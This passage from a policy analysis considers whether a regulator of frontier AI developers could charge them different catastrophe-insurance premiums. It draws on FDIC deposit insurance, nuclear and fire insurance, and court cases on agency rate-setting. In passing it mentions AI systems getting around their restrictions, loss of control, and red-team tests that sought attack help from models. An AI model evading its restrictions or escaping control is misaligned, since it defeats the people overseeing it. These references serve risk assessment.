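Staff can also raise or lower the total by up to 15 points for risks the scorecard omits. This gives them a lot of discretion over a risky bank's rate. A full reduction would cut Bank A's rate from 30 cents to about 18, while a full increase would raise it to the maximum of 35. Several banks called the adjustment too subjective. The FDIC replied that banks had themselves criticized the scorecard for leaving out factors such as the quality of their lending standards, which no ratio captures.

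The agency follows a set procedure when it uses this discretion. It consults the bank's main regulator, warns the bank a quarter before any increase, and considers the bank's reply. It also promised to make no adjustments until it had published guidelines for comment. The FDIC adopted those guidelines that September as *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011). Under an earlier and smaller version of this power, it had adjusted the rates of between 2 and 16 banks a quarter. In the third quarter of 2008, it raised rates for 14 banks and lowered them for 2.

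### Is it circular to fit rates to expert opinion?

One commenter on the rule objected that nothing connected the staff's ranking to true risk. This is a serious worry because if analysts judge banks by their capital and bad loans, those measures will predict the analysts' ranking in a statistical model, whether or not they predict failure. Examination ratings make the problem worse because they are also opinions and count for 30 percent of the performance score.

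The method wasn't completely circular, though. The FDIC used measures from one to four years before the ranking to predict how banks would look after a crisis. Putting failed and rescued banks at the bottom also tied one end of the ranking to real events. In a separate test, the FDIC tried to predict only whether a bank would fail or need significant support by the end of 2009, and mostly the same measures were statistically significant. The tenth of large banks with the worst total scores at the end of 2006 accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures over the next three years. The FDIC called this "indirect support" for a link between its experts' view and actual risk.

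All of these checks used the same crisis. The bank failures and rescues helped determine the ranking, which determined the scorecard's weights, and the scorecard was then tested on the same banks. The order of the banks that survived without help depended on opinion alone. Only failures that the designers hadn't yet seen could test the scorecard properly.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Insurance covered only a small part of its deposits, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money. But the scorecard treated checking deposits as a stable source of funding whether or not they were insured. One failure doesn't discredit a ranking of a hundred banks, but it does illustrate the main danger of fitting a formula to expert opinion, which is that the formula leaves out whatever the experts overlook.

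### What hundreds of failures added

The FDIC had much better data on small banks, because hundreds of them failed during the crisis and its aftermath. In 2016 it replaced the downgrade model with one that estimated the chance of failure directly, over three years instead of one. Examiners' ratings still limited the rates. A small bank rated 1 or 2 would start at no more than 16 cents per $100, and one rated 4 or 5 would start at no less than 16 cents, regardless of its accounts.

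The FDIC compared the old and new methods with a measure called the accuracy ratio. It is 1 if a method rates every bank that later failed as riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 if the method does no better than chance. Garnett and colleagues report these results for failures in the three years after each date:

| Forecast from the end of | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
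| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2010 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2011 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Given a random pair of banks, one that failed between 2007 and 2009 and one that didn't, the old method would have rated the failed bank riskier about 67 percent of the time, and the new method about 85 percent. The old method worked well once banks were visibly in trouble but was least accurate in 2006, when accurate prices would have done the most to restrain banks.

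The comparison favors the new method because the FDIC had based it on bank data up to 2011 and failures up to 2014, so it was tested on failures used to estimate it. A regulator in 2006 could not have built it, so the 0.35 is a better guide to what an insurer can expect from a substitute outcome before its first real test. Even 0.35 is better than a flat rate, which doesn't rank banks at all.

As the evidence improved, the FDIC let rates differ more. The highest starting rate was about a third above the lowest in 1993 and ten times the lowest in 2016. Comparing the amounts directly is misleading because in 2011 Congress had the FDIC change its exposure base from domestic deposits to roughly all of a bank's liabilities. Under the new base and the new scorecard, the large banks' share of the total bill rose from about 70 percent to 79 percent. Garnett and colleagues cite a Bank for International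 Settlements study which found that American banks responded by relying more on deposits and less on other, more volatile borrowing.

### Inspecting reactors and towns

Nuclear liability insurers have had far fewer losses to learn from than the FDIC. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, covers fewer than a hundred operating reactors. It has paid for one major accident, Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost it about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. One accident is too little data to rank plants statistically.

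The pool sends engineers to inspect and rate the plants, and premiums reportedly differ by up to about 40 percent depending on the ratings. Unlike with the federal indemnity fee, operators pay less if they run their plants better. Engineers can spot a badly run reactor because it frequently shows signs of trouble, such as unplanned shutdowns and backup equipment that fails its tests. They also know how such faults can combine to damage a reactor's core. But a single accident can't show whether a 40 percent difference is too large or too small.

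The pool handles uncertainty about the overall danger separately from differences between plants. Plants pay a cautious rate in advance, and the pool has long set aside much of each premium in a reserve. After about ten years, it returns what remains if losses across the industry have been low. Inspections affect how much one plant pays compared with another.

Fire insurers use a more explicit method, the rating schedule. A town earns points for features that engineers believe reduce fire losses, and its total determines its class. American insurers adopted a national schedule for towns in 1916. Under the modern version, a town can earn up to 50 points for its fire department, 40 for its water supply, 10 for handling emergency calls, and a few extra for prevention. A town with at least 90 points is in class 1, the best, and one with fewer than 10 is in class 10. Many insurers charge less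 for a house in a town with a better class.

The schedule helps most where insurers have the least loss experience. A town of 2,000 people may go decades without a serious fire, and insurers would give its clean record little credibility weight. But an inspector can still measure how much water its hydrants deliver. Insurers' engineers were already judging cities by inspection before the national schedule. In 1905 they reported that San Francisco had defied all underwriting experience by not burning down. Six months later, an earthquake started fires and broke the water mains, and the city burned.

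A single success proves little about a schedule's weights. Fire insurers have had a better check because thousands of towns have small fires every year, even though any one town rarely has a great fire. Insurers can therefore compare losses in class 3 with losses in class 8, and if they are the same, the schedule is wrong. Nuclear insurers can't make that comparison for catastrophes, and neither could anyone who insured frontier AI.

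### A few developers instead of thousands of banks

The FDIC's history shows that an insurer can justify a ranking without many recent losses. The FDIC ranked its best banks when few were failing, and the ranking proved accurate in the next crisis. But this doesn't refute step 3 of the argument for a uniform rate, which holds that a regulator with no losses to learn from cannot justify any ranking. The FDIC already knew from the failures of the 1980s that examination ratings and capital were related to failure, and it used that knowledge when failures became rare. An AI regulator has no such record.

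An AI regulator could look for an equivalent of a downgrade, such as a developer's model giving real help with a weapon in a test, or a system getting around its restrictions. Both happen often enough to count, but nobody has seen a catastrophe follow from either, so linking them to catastrophes would depend on an argument about how disasters happen. That argument could be strong for terrorism, where a model's help is one step in a known process, and weaker for a loss of control.

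Statistics would be almost useless with so few developers. The FDIC's scorecard for most large banks uses about ten measures, and a regression can't estimate ten weights from six companies. Testing measures one at a time would be no more reliable. If a regulator compared 20 measures unrelated to danger with its experts' ranking of six developers, on average two or three of the measures would show a correlation of 0.6 or more by chance.

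Expert rankings of developers would also be more circular than rankings of banks. The FDIC could put failed banks at the bottom, so its rankings were based partly on actual outcomes and not just on its analysts' opinions. With no failed developers, the experts might rank A above B because A publishes more safety tests. If the regulator then found that publishing safety tests predicts a high ranking, the finding would look like evidence but would only repeat the experts' original belief.

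Banks are also easier to measure than AI developers. Every quarter they report their loans, capital and income in the same format. Their managers attest to the figures, and examiners visit regularly to check them. A given share of overdue loans means much the same thing at one bank as at another. Developers have no common reporting standard like this, and a safety test that one designs for its own model may not be comparable with a rival's.

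The pace of change in AI may be the hardest difference to overcome. The FDIC found three-year forecasts more useful than one-year forecasts because loans take time to go bad, but three years would cover several generations of frontier models. SaferAI's estimates went out of date in about six months, less time than the FDIC allows between some examinations. A rating would have to apply to a particular model and its safeguards, and expire when the developer replaced either.

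Nuclear insurance is the closest of the three cases to frontier AI in its number of customers and the rarity of accidents. It shows that insurers will set different rates based on inspections even when they have almost no losses to learn from. But nuclear inspectors examine machines that stay in place for decades and fail in ways that physicists largely understand. An inspector of frontier AI could often establish that one developer has a safeguard another lacks, as a fire inspector establishes that a town has hydrants. It is much harder to judge how much credit the safeguard should earn toward a lower rate, because no one has yet seen it work or fail in a catastrophe.

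## On what legal grounds could a developer challenge a higher rate, or a flat one?

If a regulator charged developer B more than developer A because B lacked one of A's safeguards, B might challenge the difference in an American court. The regulator's chances of winning would depend on the law that created the backstop and on how well it had explained its choice. If it charged both the same rate, A could sue instead.

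### What Congress could say about the rate

Congress could fix a flat rate itself, as it did for bank deposits in 1933. The regulator would then have no choice to defend, and a developer could only argue that the law was unconstitutional. Such arguments rarely defeat economic laws. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that Congress needs no evidence for the distinctions it draws, as long as someone can conceive of a rational reason for them. The Constitution requires federal excise taxes to be "uniform throughout the United States", but the Court treats this as a rule about geography, so it wouldn't stop Congress from charging two companies different rates.

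If Congress ordered risk-based premiums, a flat rate might be unlawful. The 1991 law on deposit insurance tied each bank's premium to the probability that the insurance fund would lose money on that bank. Under similar wording, an AI regulator would struggle to defend a single rate unless it found that all developers were about equally risky. The regulator might argue that it had put them all in one risk class, or that charging by computing power already accounted for risk.

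A court would decide for itself whether "risk-based" could mean that. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable, a practice called Chevron deference. Judges still defer when a law gives an agency discretion. Justice Kavanaugh (2025) explained in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that they then ask only whether the agency acted reasonably and gave a reasonable explanation. In his example, a law requires "detailed" environmental reports. Judges decide what "detailed" means, but the agency mostly decides which details a report needs. In the same way, judges would decide what "risk-based" means, and the regulator would decide whether B is riskier than A.

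Congress might instead tell the regulator only to charge an "appropriate" premium. In Loper Bright, the Court cited that word as one Congress uses to give an agency some flexibility. The regulator could then probably charge all developers the same rate or vary the rate between them, but its choice would have to survive arbitrary-and-capricious review.

### What an agency has to explain

The leading case on this review arose from a 1977 rule that required carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The Department of Transportation expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The department's safety agency decided it couldn't reliably predict even a 5-point rise in the percentage of people wearing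 belts, and it dropped the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion. State Farm and other insurers sued.

Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, set out what judges should look for. They must not replace the agency's judgment with their own. But the agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule normally fails if the agency:

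- relied on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider
- ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to count as expert judgment

Judges consider only the reasons that the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't add better ones later.

All nine justices faulted the agency for never considering a rule that required airbags alone, even though the agency still believed airbags worked. Five of them also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency distrusted the surveys because the drivers weren't typical buyers and their cars wouldn't start unless the belts were fastened. The majority accepted that criticism but said the agency had overlooked that an automatic belt,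 once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it, whereas a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip. Between 20 and 50 percent of drivers already wore belts sometimes, so inertia might make them wear automatic belts more often.

The carmakers' association and the government argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits justified dropping it. White agreed that an agency may act on serious doubts, even without direct evidence, if the record supports them and the agency explains its reasoning. But it may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty' as a justification for its actions". It must discuss the evidence it has and generally explain why it acted before looking for more.

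A regulator therefore can't defend a flat rate just by saying AI risk is deeply uncertain. It would have to explain why the uncertainty calls for equal rates rather than, for example, rates that reflect part of the estimated difference. If A has a safeguard that B lacks, the regulator would also have to consider how the safeguard works, even if nobody has measured its effect on catastrophes. However, four justices dissented from this part of the decision. Justice Rehnquist wrote for them that the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts, though its explanation was "by no means a model". A court that shared his view would demand less from a regulator that chose a flat rate.

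White also held that the test is the same whether an agency adds a rule or removes one, but that an agency must explain a change in policy. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Court added that the agency need not convince judges that its new policy is better than the old one. A regulator that began with a flat rate could therefore replace it later if it had good reasons. Bewley's rule would favor the status quo much more strongly.

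### Predictions that nobody can check

A defender of the flat rate might cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same month as *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume, for every plant, that buried waste would never leak once its underground store was sealed. The commission admitted that this was uncertain, since water might enter the store after an earthquake or a meteor strike. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice O'Connor (1983) wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

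O'Connor also reasoned that the commission had disclosed its doubts and used the assumption for a limited purpose. It had balanced this optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the store closed. A single figure for all plants made sense because every plant, whatever its design, would send its waste to the same kind of common store.

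Some inputs to an AI premium are shared, like the waste store in Baltimore Gas. For example, a regulator could estimate the number of criminal groups in the world once and apply that estimate to every developer. But each developer has its own safeguards, so Baltimore Gas supports a common estimate of shared dangers better than it supports a flat rate. The Court's deference in that case could equally protect a regulator that predicted B's models were twice as dangerous as A's, if the regulator was open about its doubts.

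An agency also doesn't have to do all the research itself. In FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021), critics argued that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had used flawed data to predict how looser media ownership rules would affect women and minority owners. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holding Emphasizes Importance of Building an Administrative Record* (2021) explains that the FCC had repeatedly asked for better data and received none, so the Court let it rely on the data it had. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That FCC Permissibly Relaxed Media Ownership Limits* quotes the Court's conclusion that agencies have no general duty to "conduct or commission their own empirical or statistical studies". An AI regulator therefore wouldn't need years of safety research before it set a rate. A developer that had refused to share its test results would have a weak argument that the regulator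 had too little data.

In the Seven County case, the Court deferred to an agency that had written more than 3,600 pages on the environmental effects of an 88-mile railroad in Utah. The agency hadn't fully studied the oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage, which the lower court thought important. Kavanaugh wrote that courts should accept such choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. The case also concerned a law that requires agencies only to prepare a report, so judges may defer less under a law on premiums. But Kavanaugh described deference to scientific predictions as a settled principle of administrative law in general.

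### When uncertainty is no excuse

Agencies can still lose if they leave a serious objection unanswered, as in the Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written one air pollution plan for 23 states. It set a uniform level of spending on pollution controls at the point where more spending would bring little further benefit. Commenters warned that this point might change if some states dropped out. Courts then blocked the plan's legal basis in 12 of the states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions that the EPA had hoped to address.

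The EPA had responded to the commenters by saying that the plan would stay in force for whichever states remained. By a vote of 5 to 4, the Supreme Court suspended the plan for the challengers while their case continued. The majority wrote that this response proved the EPA knew of the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The dissenters said the EPA's method didn't appear to depend on the number of states. The majority wouldn't consider this defense because the government's lawyers hadn't made it.

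Uniformity didn't protect the plan, and a flat premium could fail for a similar reason. If a regulator calculates the rate by assuming that six developers will share the cost, it needs to be able to answer a commenter who asks what happens when two of them merge or leave the market.

The EPA had also lost when it declined to make a judgment at all. It had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because the science of climate change was uncertain. The law required it to regulate any pollutant from new cars that, in its judgment, contributed to dangerous air pollution. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five Supreme Court justices held that the agency could decline to decide if the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment, but had to say so. "Residual uncertainty" was not enough, nor were policy reasons unrelated to whether the gases contributed to dangerous air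 pollution. Justice Scalia (2007) objected in dissent that this left the agency with only one acceptable reason for waiting.

If Congress told a regulator to charge each developer according to its risk, this decision would make it hard for the regulator to choose a flat rate just because the risk was uncertain. The regulator would have to find that it couldn't reasonably judge how developers differed in risk, and disagreement among experts about the overall level of risk wouldn't be enough to support that finding. If the law didn't require a judgment about each developer, the decision would matter much less.

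### Can Congress leave the amount to the regulator?

A developer could also argue that Congress had unlawfully given its own power to the regulator. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In FCC v. Consumers' Research, the Supreme Court (2025) applied this test to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the phone companies' expected revenue, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own expected revenue. The percentage was 25.2 in the first quarter of 2022.

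The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on any such charge, but the Supreme Court refused to require one. The law told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programs, meaning no less and no more than they needed. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Kagan conceded in her majority opinion that this word alone didn't settle the matter. The law also specified whom the programs should help and how to decide which services to subsidize.

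The word "sufficient" would limit a catastrophe premium less than it limits the FCC's charges. The FCC can predict next quarter's subsidies fairly well, but the expected cost of an AI backstop depends on the disputed chance of a disaster. In the earlier example, a different estimate for the rarer accident raised the expected loss from $100 million to $550 million, and a regulator could call a premium based on either figure sufficient. Congress could answer this objection by setting a target for the size of the fund, as it once did for the FDIC, or by listing the factors the regulator must consider.

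Consumers' Research also matters to any plan that uses private firms to rate developers. A company owned by an association of phone companies estimates the fund's costs and collects the money. The Court accepted this because the FCC makes the decisions and treats the company's estimates as advice. An AI regulator could consult auditors or an industry mutual in the same way, but letting them set the rates would be risky.

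The phone companies all pay the same percentage, so their charge is flat in the sense used for AI premiums. The law requires contributions to be "equitable and nondiscriminatory", but the challengers didn't dispute that the charge met this standard. The case therefore doesn't establish that equal rates are fair when companies pose different risks.

### When a risk class has one member

With only five or six frontier developers, the highest risk class might contain a single company. That company could argue that the government had singled it out, violating its constitutional right to equal protection. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of claim, known as a "class of one" claim, in Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000). Officials had refused to connect Grace Olech's house to the water supply unless she gave them access to a 33-foot strip of her land, though they had asked other owners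 for only 15 feet. The Court let her sue because she alleged that the officials had intentionally treated her differently from people in the same situation without a rational reason.

B would find it hard to win such a case, because it would have to show that A was similar in every way that matters, and judges usually accept any plausible reason for a difference, even one the officials never gave. Courts can still strike down extreme differences. In Allegheny Pittsburgh Coal v. County Commission (1989), the Supreme Court ruled for companies whose land a West Virginia county had valued at 8 to 35 times as much as comparable land, although state law called for equal treatment. Three years later, in Nordlinger v. Hahn, the Court upheld large differences in California's property taxes, because the state had deliberately chosen to base the tax on purchase price and had plausible reasons for doing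 so.

B's best legal argument may depend on how the regulator reached its rating. In Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), the Court rejected class-of-one claims by public employees, partly because some decisions necessarily rest on subjective judgments about individuals. B's equal protection claim would therefore be weak if experts rated it on their overall impression, but B could more easily argue that the regulator hadn't adequately explained the rating. If the regulator used a published formula, B could point to any unexplained departure from it.

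A small class may also be entitled to more procedure. In Londoner v. Denver (1908), the Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing before the city charged each of them for a street according to the benefit to their land. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), it required no individual hearings when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. A surcharge based on B's own conduct looks more like Londoner, and a flat rate for the whole industry looks more like Bi-Metallic. This gives a flat rate a legal advantage, but only in how much procedure the regulator owes, and the regulator must still explain the rate.

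### The insurance rule against unfair discrimination

State insurance laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Under a common definition, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if differences in price don't fairly reflect differences in expected losses and expenses, after allowing for practical limits. An insurer may charge two customers different rates if the difference reflects their risks with reasonable accuracy. Charging them the same rate can also be unfairly discriminatory if one is clearly half as risky as the other, unless the insurer has a practical reason for not measuring the difference.

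The rule wouldn't bind a federal backstop unless Congress chose to apply it. States can't regulate the federal government's own activities without its consent, and federal officials already set flood insurance rates without state approval. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves regulating private insurance mostly to the states, but federal law overrides state law when Congress legislates specifically about insurance.

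Congress could write the same standard into the law creating the backstop, or let the states enforce it on the private insurers that cover losses below the backstop. It left enforcement to the states in 2002, when the terrorism backstop law preserved their power to reject insurers' rates as unfairly discriminatory. Even for private cover, the rule might have little effect on frontier developers, because many states exempt insurance for large commercial customers from much of their rate review, and the specialist insurers that take on unusual risks are usually exempt too.

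### An order charging B twice A's rate

Suppose Congress tells a regulator to collect "sufficient" premiums and to divide them as it finds "appropriate". As in the earlier example, the regulator needs $120 million, and A's models answer three times as many requests as B's. The regulator charges B twice A's rate per request, so A owes $72 million and B owes $48 million, $18 million more than B would owe at a flat rate.

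The regulator gives two reasons. Testers tried 200 times to get serious help with an attack from each developer's best model, and succeeded 10 times with A's and 20 times with B's. A also lets outsiders test its models before release, and B doesn't.

B would probably argue first that the test was too small. If the attempts were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of B's failure rate to A's would run from just under 1 to about 4, so the true rates might be almost equal. With 1,000 attempts on each model and the same failure rates, the interval would narrow to between about 1.4 and 2.8. The regulator could cite Prometheus to argue that it has no general duty to conduct studies. But more attempts would cost little, and White expected an agency to explain why it hadn't looked for more evidence before dropping a rule. A careful regulator would run the larger test or explain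 why it couldn't.

B's best objection may be that the test covers only misuse. Suppose half of A's expected loss per request comes from misuse and half from loss of control over its models. If B's expected loss per request is twice A's for misuse but the same for loss of control, its total risk per request is only 1.5 times A's. The correct bills would then be $80 million for A and $40 million for B. A regulator that doubled B's rate without considering loss of control would have ignored an important aspect of the problem. It could defend the doubling by explaining why it thought misuse caused nearly all the danger, or why B's refusal of outside tests also made loss of control more likely.

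B might also argue that it had replaced the model before the order took effect. The regulator could respond by testing the new model or by explaining why the old results still apply. B would have a stronger argument if it had never seen A's results. Since a 1973 decision about cement plants, the federal appeals court in Washington has required agencies to disclose the technical data behind their rules in time for the public to comment. Test details may be trade secrets or instructions for an attack, so the regulator might have to let B's lawyers and experts examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

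Finally, B could propose a smaller surcharge, or one that ends once B admits outside testers. White wrote that an agency doesn't have to consider every conceivable alternative, but after the Ohio decision, an agency takes a legal risk if it ignores one that a commenter has clearly raised.

A court would probably uphold the order if the regulator had answered these objections and disclosed its doubts, even if the judges would have chosen a different ratio. An order justified only by calling B "less careful" would probably fail. The regulator needs a reasoned link between the evidence and the rates, which is possible without any record of losses. It doesn't have to prove that B will cause more catastrophes, so the standard in step 4 of the argument for a uniform rate is lower than it may seem.

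If the regulator had the same test results and chose a flat rate, A would pay $90 million instead of $72 million and could sue. The regulator might say that the test was too small, that developers would train their models to pass it, or that assessments would cost more than they saved. Any of these could be a good defense if the regulator had included it in the order and supported it with evidence, but citing "deep uncertainty" alone would not be enough.

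### What a successful challenge would change

A developer that won its challenge would usually get a new decision, which might not lower its rate. In State Farm, the Court sent the case back to the agency, and Rehnquist noted that the agency could still drop the whole requirement if it gave a rational explanation. Instead, according to the Department of Justice, the government adopted a new rule that phased in automatic protection from September 1986, almost five years after it had dropped the old one. Frontier developers would replace their models several times during a dispute that long.

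Judges might still hear a challenge to a rate that had expired. The phone companies' percentage lasts only three months, which is too short for a lawsuit to finish. The Court still agreed to decide Consumers' Research because the challengers would probably face the same kind of charge again.

A court can cancel the order or leave it in force while the regulator reconsiders. Kavanaugh wrote that a flaw in an environmental report doesn't necessarily require judges to cancel the project it concerns. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, notes that this could be read as an endorsement of the second option, which lower courts use but the Supreme Court has never ruled on. The choice would affect how much money the backstop collected:

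| Outcome | A pays | B pays | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order stays in force | $72 million | $48 million | $120 million |
| The court cancels only B's surcharge, and B pays the flat rate | $72 million | $30 million | $102 million |
| Both pay the flat rate | $90 million | $30 million | $120 million |
| The regulator reduces the ratio to 1.5 | $80 million | $40 million | $120 million |

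Canceling only B's surcharge would leave the backstop $18 million short. The regulator should therefore explain in advance what happens to A's rate if B's surcharge is canceled, since the EPA faced legal trouble over a similar question.

B might ask a court to suspend the surcharge during the case, especially if it couldn't get its money back. In Consumers' Research, the Court doubted whether judges could order refunds of charges companies had already paid. Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* concludes from the Ohio case that costs a company can't recover may justify a suspension. The challengers there expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the Court found strong interests on both sides, so it decided the request on who was likely to win. By contrast, an $18 million surcharge is about 0.09 percent of a year's sales for a developer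 with $20 billion in revenue. Congress could make such requests less urgent by having the regulator hold disputed premiums in a separate account and return them with interest if the developer wins.

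## What happened when risk-based charges were taken to court?

Ten American states have sued over federal flood insurance premiums that vary by house, and European banks have sued over payments to a rescue fund that vary by bank. Developer B might face a similar charge. The Pentagon singled out one frontier developer, Anthropic, as a risk and excluded the company from its supply chain. Two courts disagreed about the government's reasons for that decision, which did not involve a premium.

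### Flood premiums for one house at a time

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the federal flood insurance program, which has about 4.5 million policies. Until 2021, the premium for a house in a high-risk area depended mainly on its flood map zone and its height relative to the level that floodwater has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year. The owners of two houses in the same zone and at the same relative height could pay the same rate even if one house stood beside the river and the other half a mile away.

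FEMA's new method, Risk Rating 2.0, estimates the expected loss for each building. It uses catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms, calculate how deep the water would be at a given address and convert the depth into repair costs. Suppose a house has a 2 percent yearly chance of a shallow flood that does $40,000 of damage and a 0.5 percent chance of a deep one that does $150,000. Its expected loss is $800 + $750 = $1,550 a year. If the owner raises the house so that the shallow flood no longer reaches it and the deep one does only $40,000 of damage, the expected loss falls to $200 a year.

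FEMA combines several flood models, some of them privately owned, with facts about the building, such as its foundation and replacement cost. It can therefore charge two houses different rates even if neither has ever flooded. Flood modelers can test their work against river gauges and decades of claims. An AI regulator that wanted to set premiums this way would lack comparable data on catastrophes.

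The change upset many owners because it removed a cross-subsidy. Frank (2026), in *Trump Admin Fights Republican Effort To Lower Flood Insurance Costs*, reports that decades of discounts had led the government to understate the risk to millions of properties. Premiums are falling for only about 20 percent of policies. If an AI regulator began with a flat rate and later charged developers different rates, those that had been paying too little would have the same reason to sue.

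### What the states object to

Louisiana and nine other states filed their complaint in June 2023, joined by Louisiana parishes, towns and levee districts. According to the Climate Litigation Database, they argue that the method "ignores historical observed flood events" and flood protection that has been shown to work. They also object that they can't examine the private models, and that FEMA changed its rates without first proposing a rule for public comment. FEMA has published its rating factors and a description of the method, but a property owner can't use them to rerun a private company's simulation.

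The objection about flood protection may be the most serious, because federal law requires FEMA to consider what owners have done to reduce flood damage. FEMA does give credit for some measures, such as raising a house or moving its heating equipment upstairs. For a levee district, the question is whether FEMA's models adequately account for protection that a whole community has paid for. An AI developer whose expensive safeguard earned no discount could make a similar complaint, and would have a stronger case if Congress had required the regulator to consider safeguards.

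In March 2024, Judge Darrel Papillion, a federal judge in New Orleans, refused to block the new rates while the case continued. The rates had been fully in place since April 2023, and he wrote that blocking them might cause problems (WGCU News, 2024). He let the ten states and three parishes go on with their lawsuit, according to the Climate Litigation Database. *Statement from Attorney General Liz Murrill on lawsuit challenging FEMA's Risk Rating*, from the Louisiana Attorney General, calls the ruling disappointing but says that all but one of the claims can proceed and that the judge recognized irreparable harm to policyholders.

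Papillion rejected the request because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that any such harm would outweigh the harm to FEMA and the public. He didn't consider whether they were likely to win. In August 2026, the Justice Department asked him to dismiss the case. By then the Trump administration was defending the method against ten Republican attorneys general, although FEMA had introduced it under President Biden. More than three years after the states sued, the court had not decided whether the method was lawful, and FEMA was still using it.

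Some of the delay comes from a dispute over standing, which requires plaintiffs to have suffered the kind of injury that lets someone sue. In a brief defending the new rates, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the plaintiffs lacked it. Homeowners' premiums affect a state only indirectly. The question wouldn't arise for AI, because a developer that had received a bill would clearly have standing.

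Congress has softened the new flood rates by capping most yearly increases at 18 percent, so a premium that has to rise from $700 to $1,300 takes four years to get there. A cap reduces the harm in any one year, which probably makes it harder to persuade a judge to block a rate quickly. But it would work badly for frontier AI. Under the same cap, B's bill would take three years to rise from the $30 million it owed at a flat rate to the $48 million it owed at double A's rate, and B would have replaced its models several times by then.

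### How European banks share the cost of rescues

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) handles the failure of large banks in the euro area. It manages a fund that banks filled through yearly contributions between 2016 and 2023. Most small banks paid fixed sums. Each larger bank paid a share of the year's total:

contribution = total × (bank's size × its risk factor) / (sum of size × risk factor for all these banks)

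A bank's size here means its liabilities minus its own capital and insured deposits. The risk factor ranges from 0.8 to 1.5, so the riskiest bank pays almost 1.9 times as much per euro of these liabilities as the safest.

The SRB calculates the risk factor from several indicators, such as how much capital a bank holds and how it funds itself. For each indicator, it sorts the banks into groups of about equal size and scores each bank by its group. It then combines the scores using set weights and converts the result to the scale from 0.8 to 1.5.

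A bank's bill therefore depends on its competitors in two ways. If they build up more capital, the bank may move into a riskier group even if it has changed nothing. And because every bank pays a share of a fixed total, its bill rises if the others shrink. So a bank can't check its bill without information about its competitors that the SRB has to keep secret.

Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a large German public bank, challenged its contribution for 2017. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the SRB's decision in September 2020 because the bank couldn't verify the calculation. GlobalCapital's *EU Court backs banks suing Single Resolution Board over fund contributions* reports that the court annulled three such decisions and called the process "inherently opaque". The court blamed the European Commission's rules as well as the SRB, because the rules made each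 bank's contribution depend on its rivals' confidential data.

The SRB and the Commission appealed to the EU's highest court. In July 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P* (2021) set aside the lower court's ruling, partly because that court had misunderstood how much an agency must explain, but annulled the decision about Landesbank again on narrower grounds. The SRB may protect business secrets and doesn't have to give a bank enough data to recalculate its bill, but it must tell the bank enough to understand how its position was compared with other banks'. It could do so by publishing the boundaries of each risk group without naming the banks in it. The SRB had not given Landesbank that information.

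The court upheld the Commission's formula, according to Agence Europe's *Court confirms legality of EU rules on calculation of ex-ante contributions*. It annulled the Single Resolution Board (SRB)'s decision about Landesbank, but never found that Landesbank had paid too much. The SRB welcomed the "legal clarity" and didn't have to change its ranking. MLex's *Landesbank Baden-Württemberg resolution-fee quash must be carefully considered, SRB says* (2021) reported that the court gave the SRB six months to produce a new decision.

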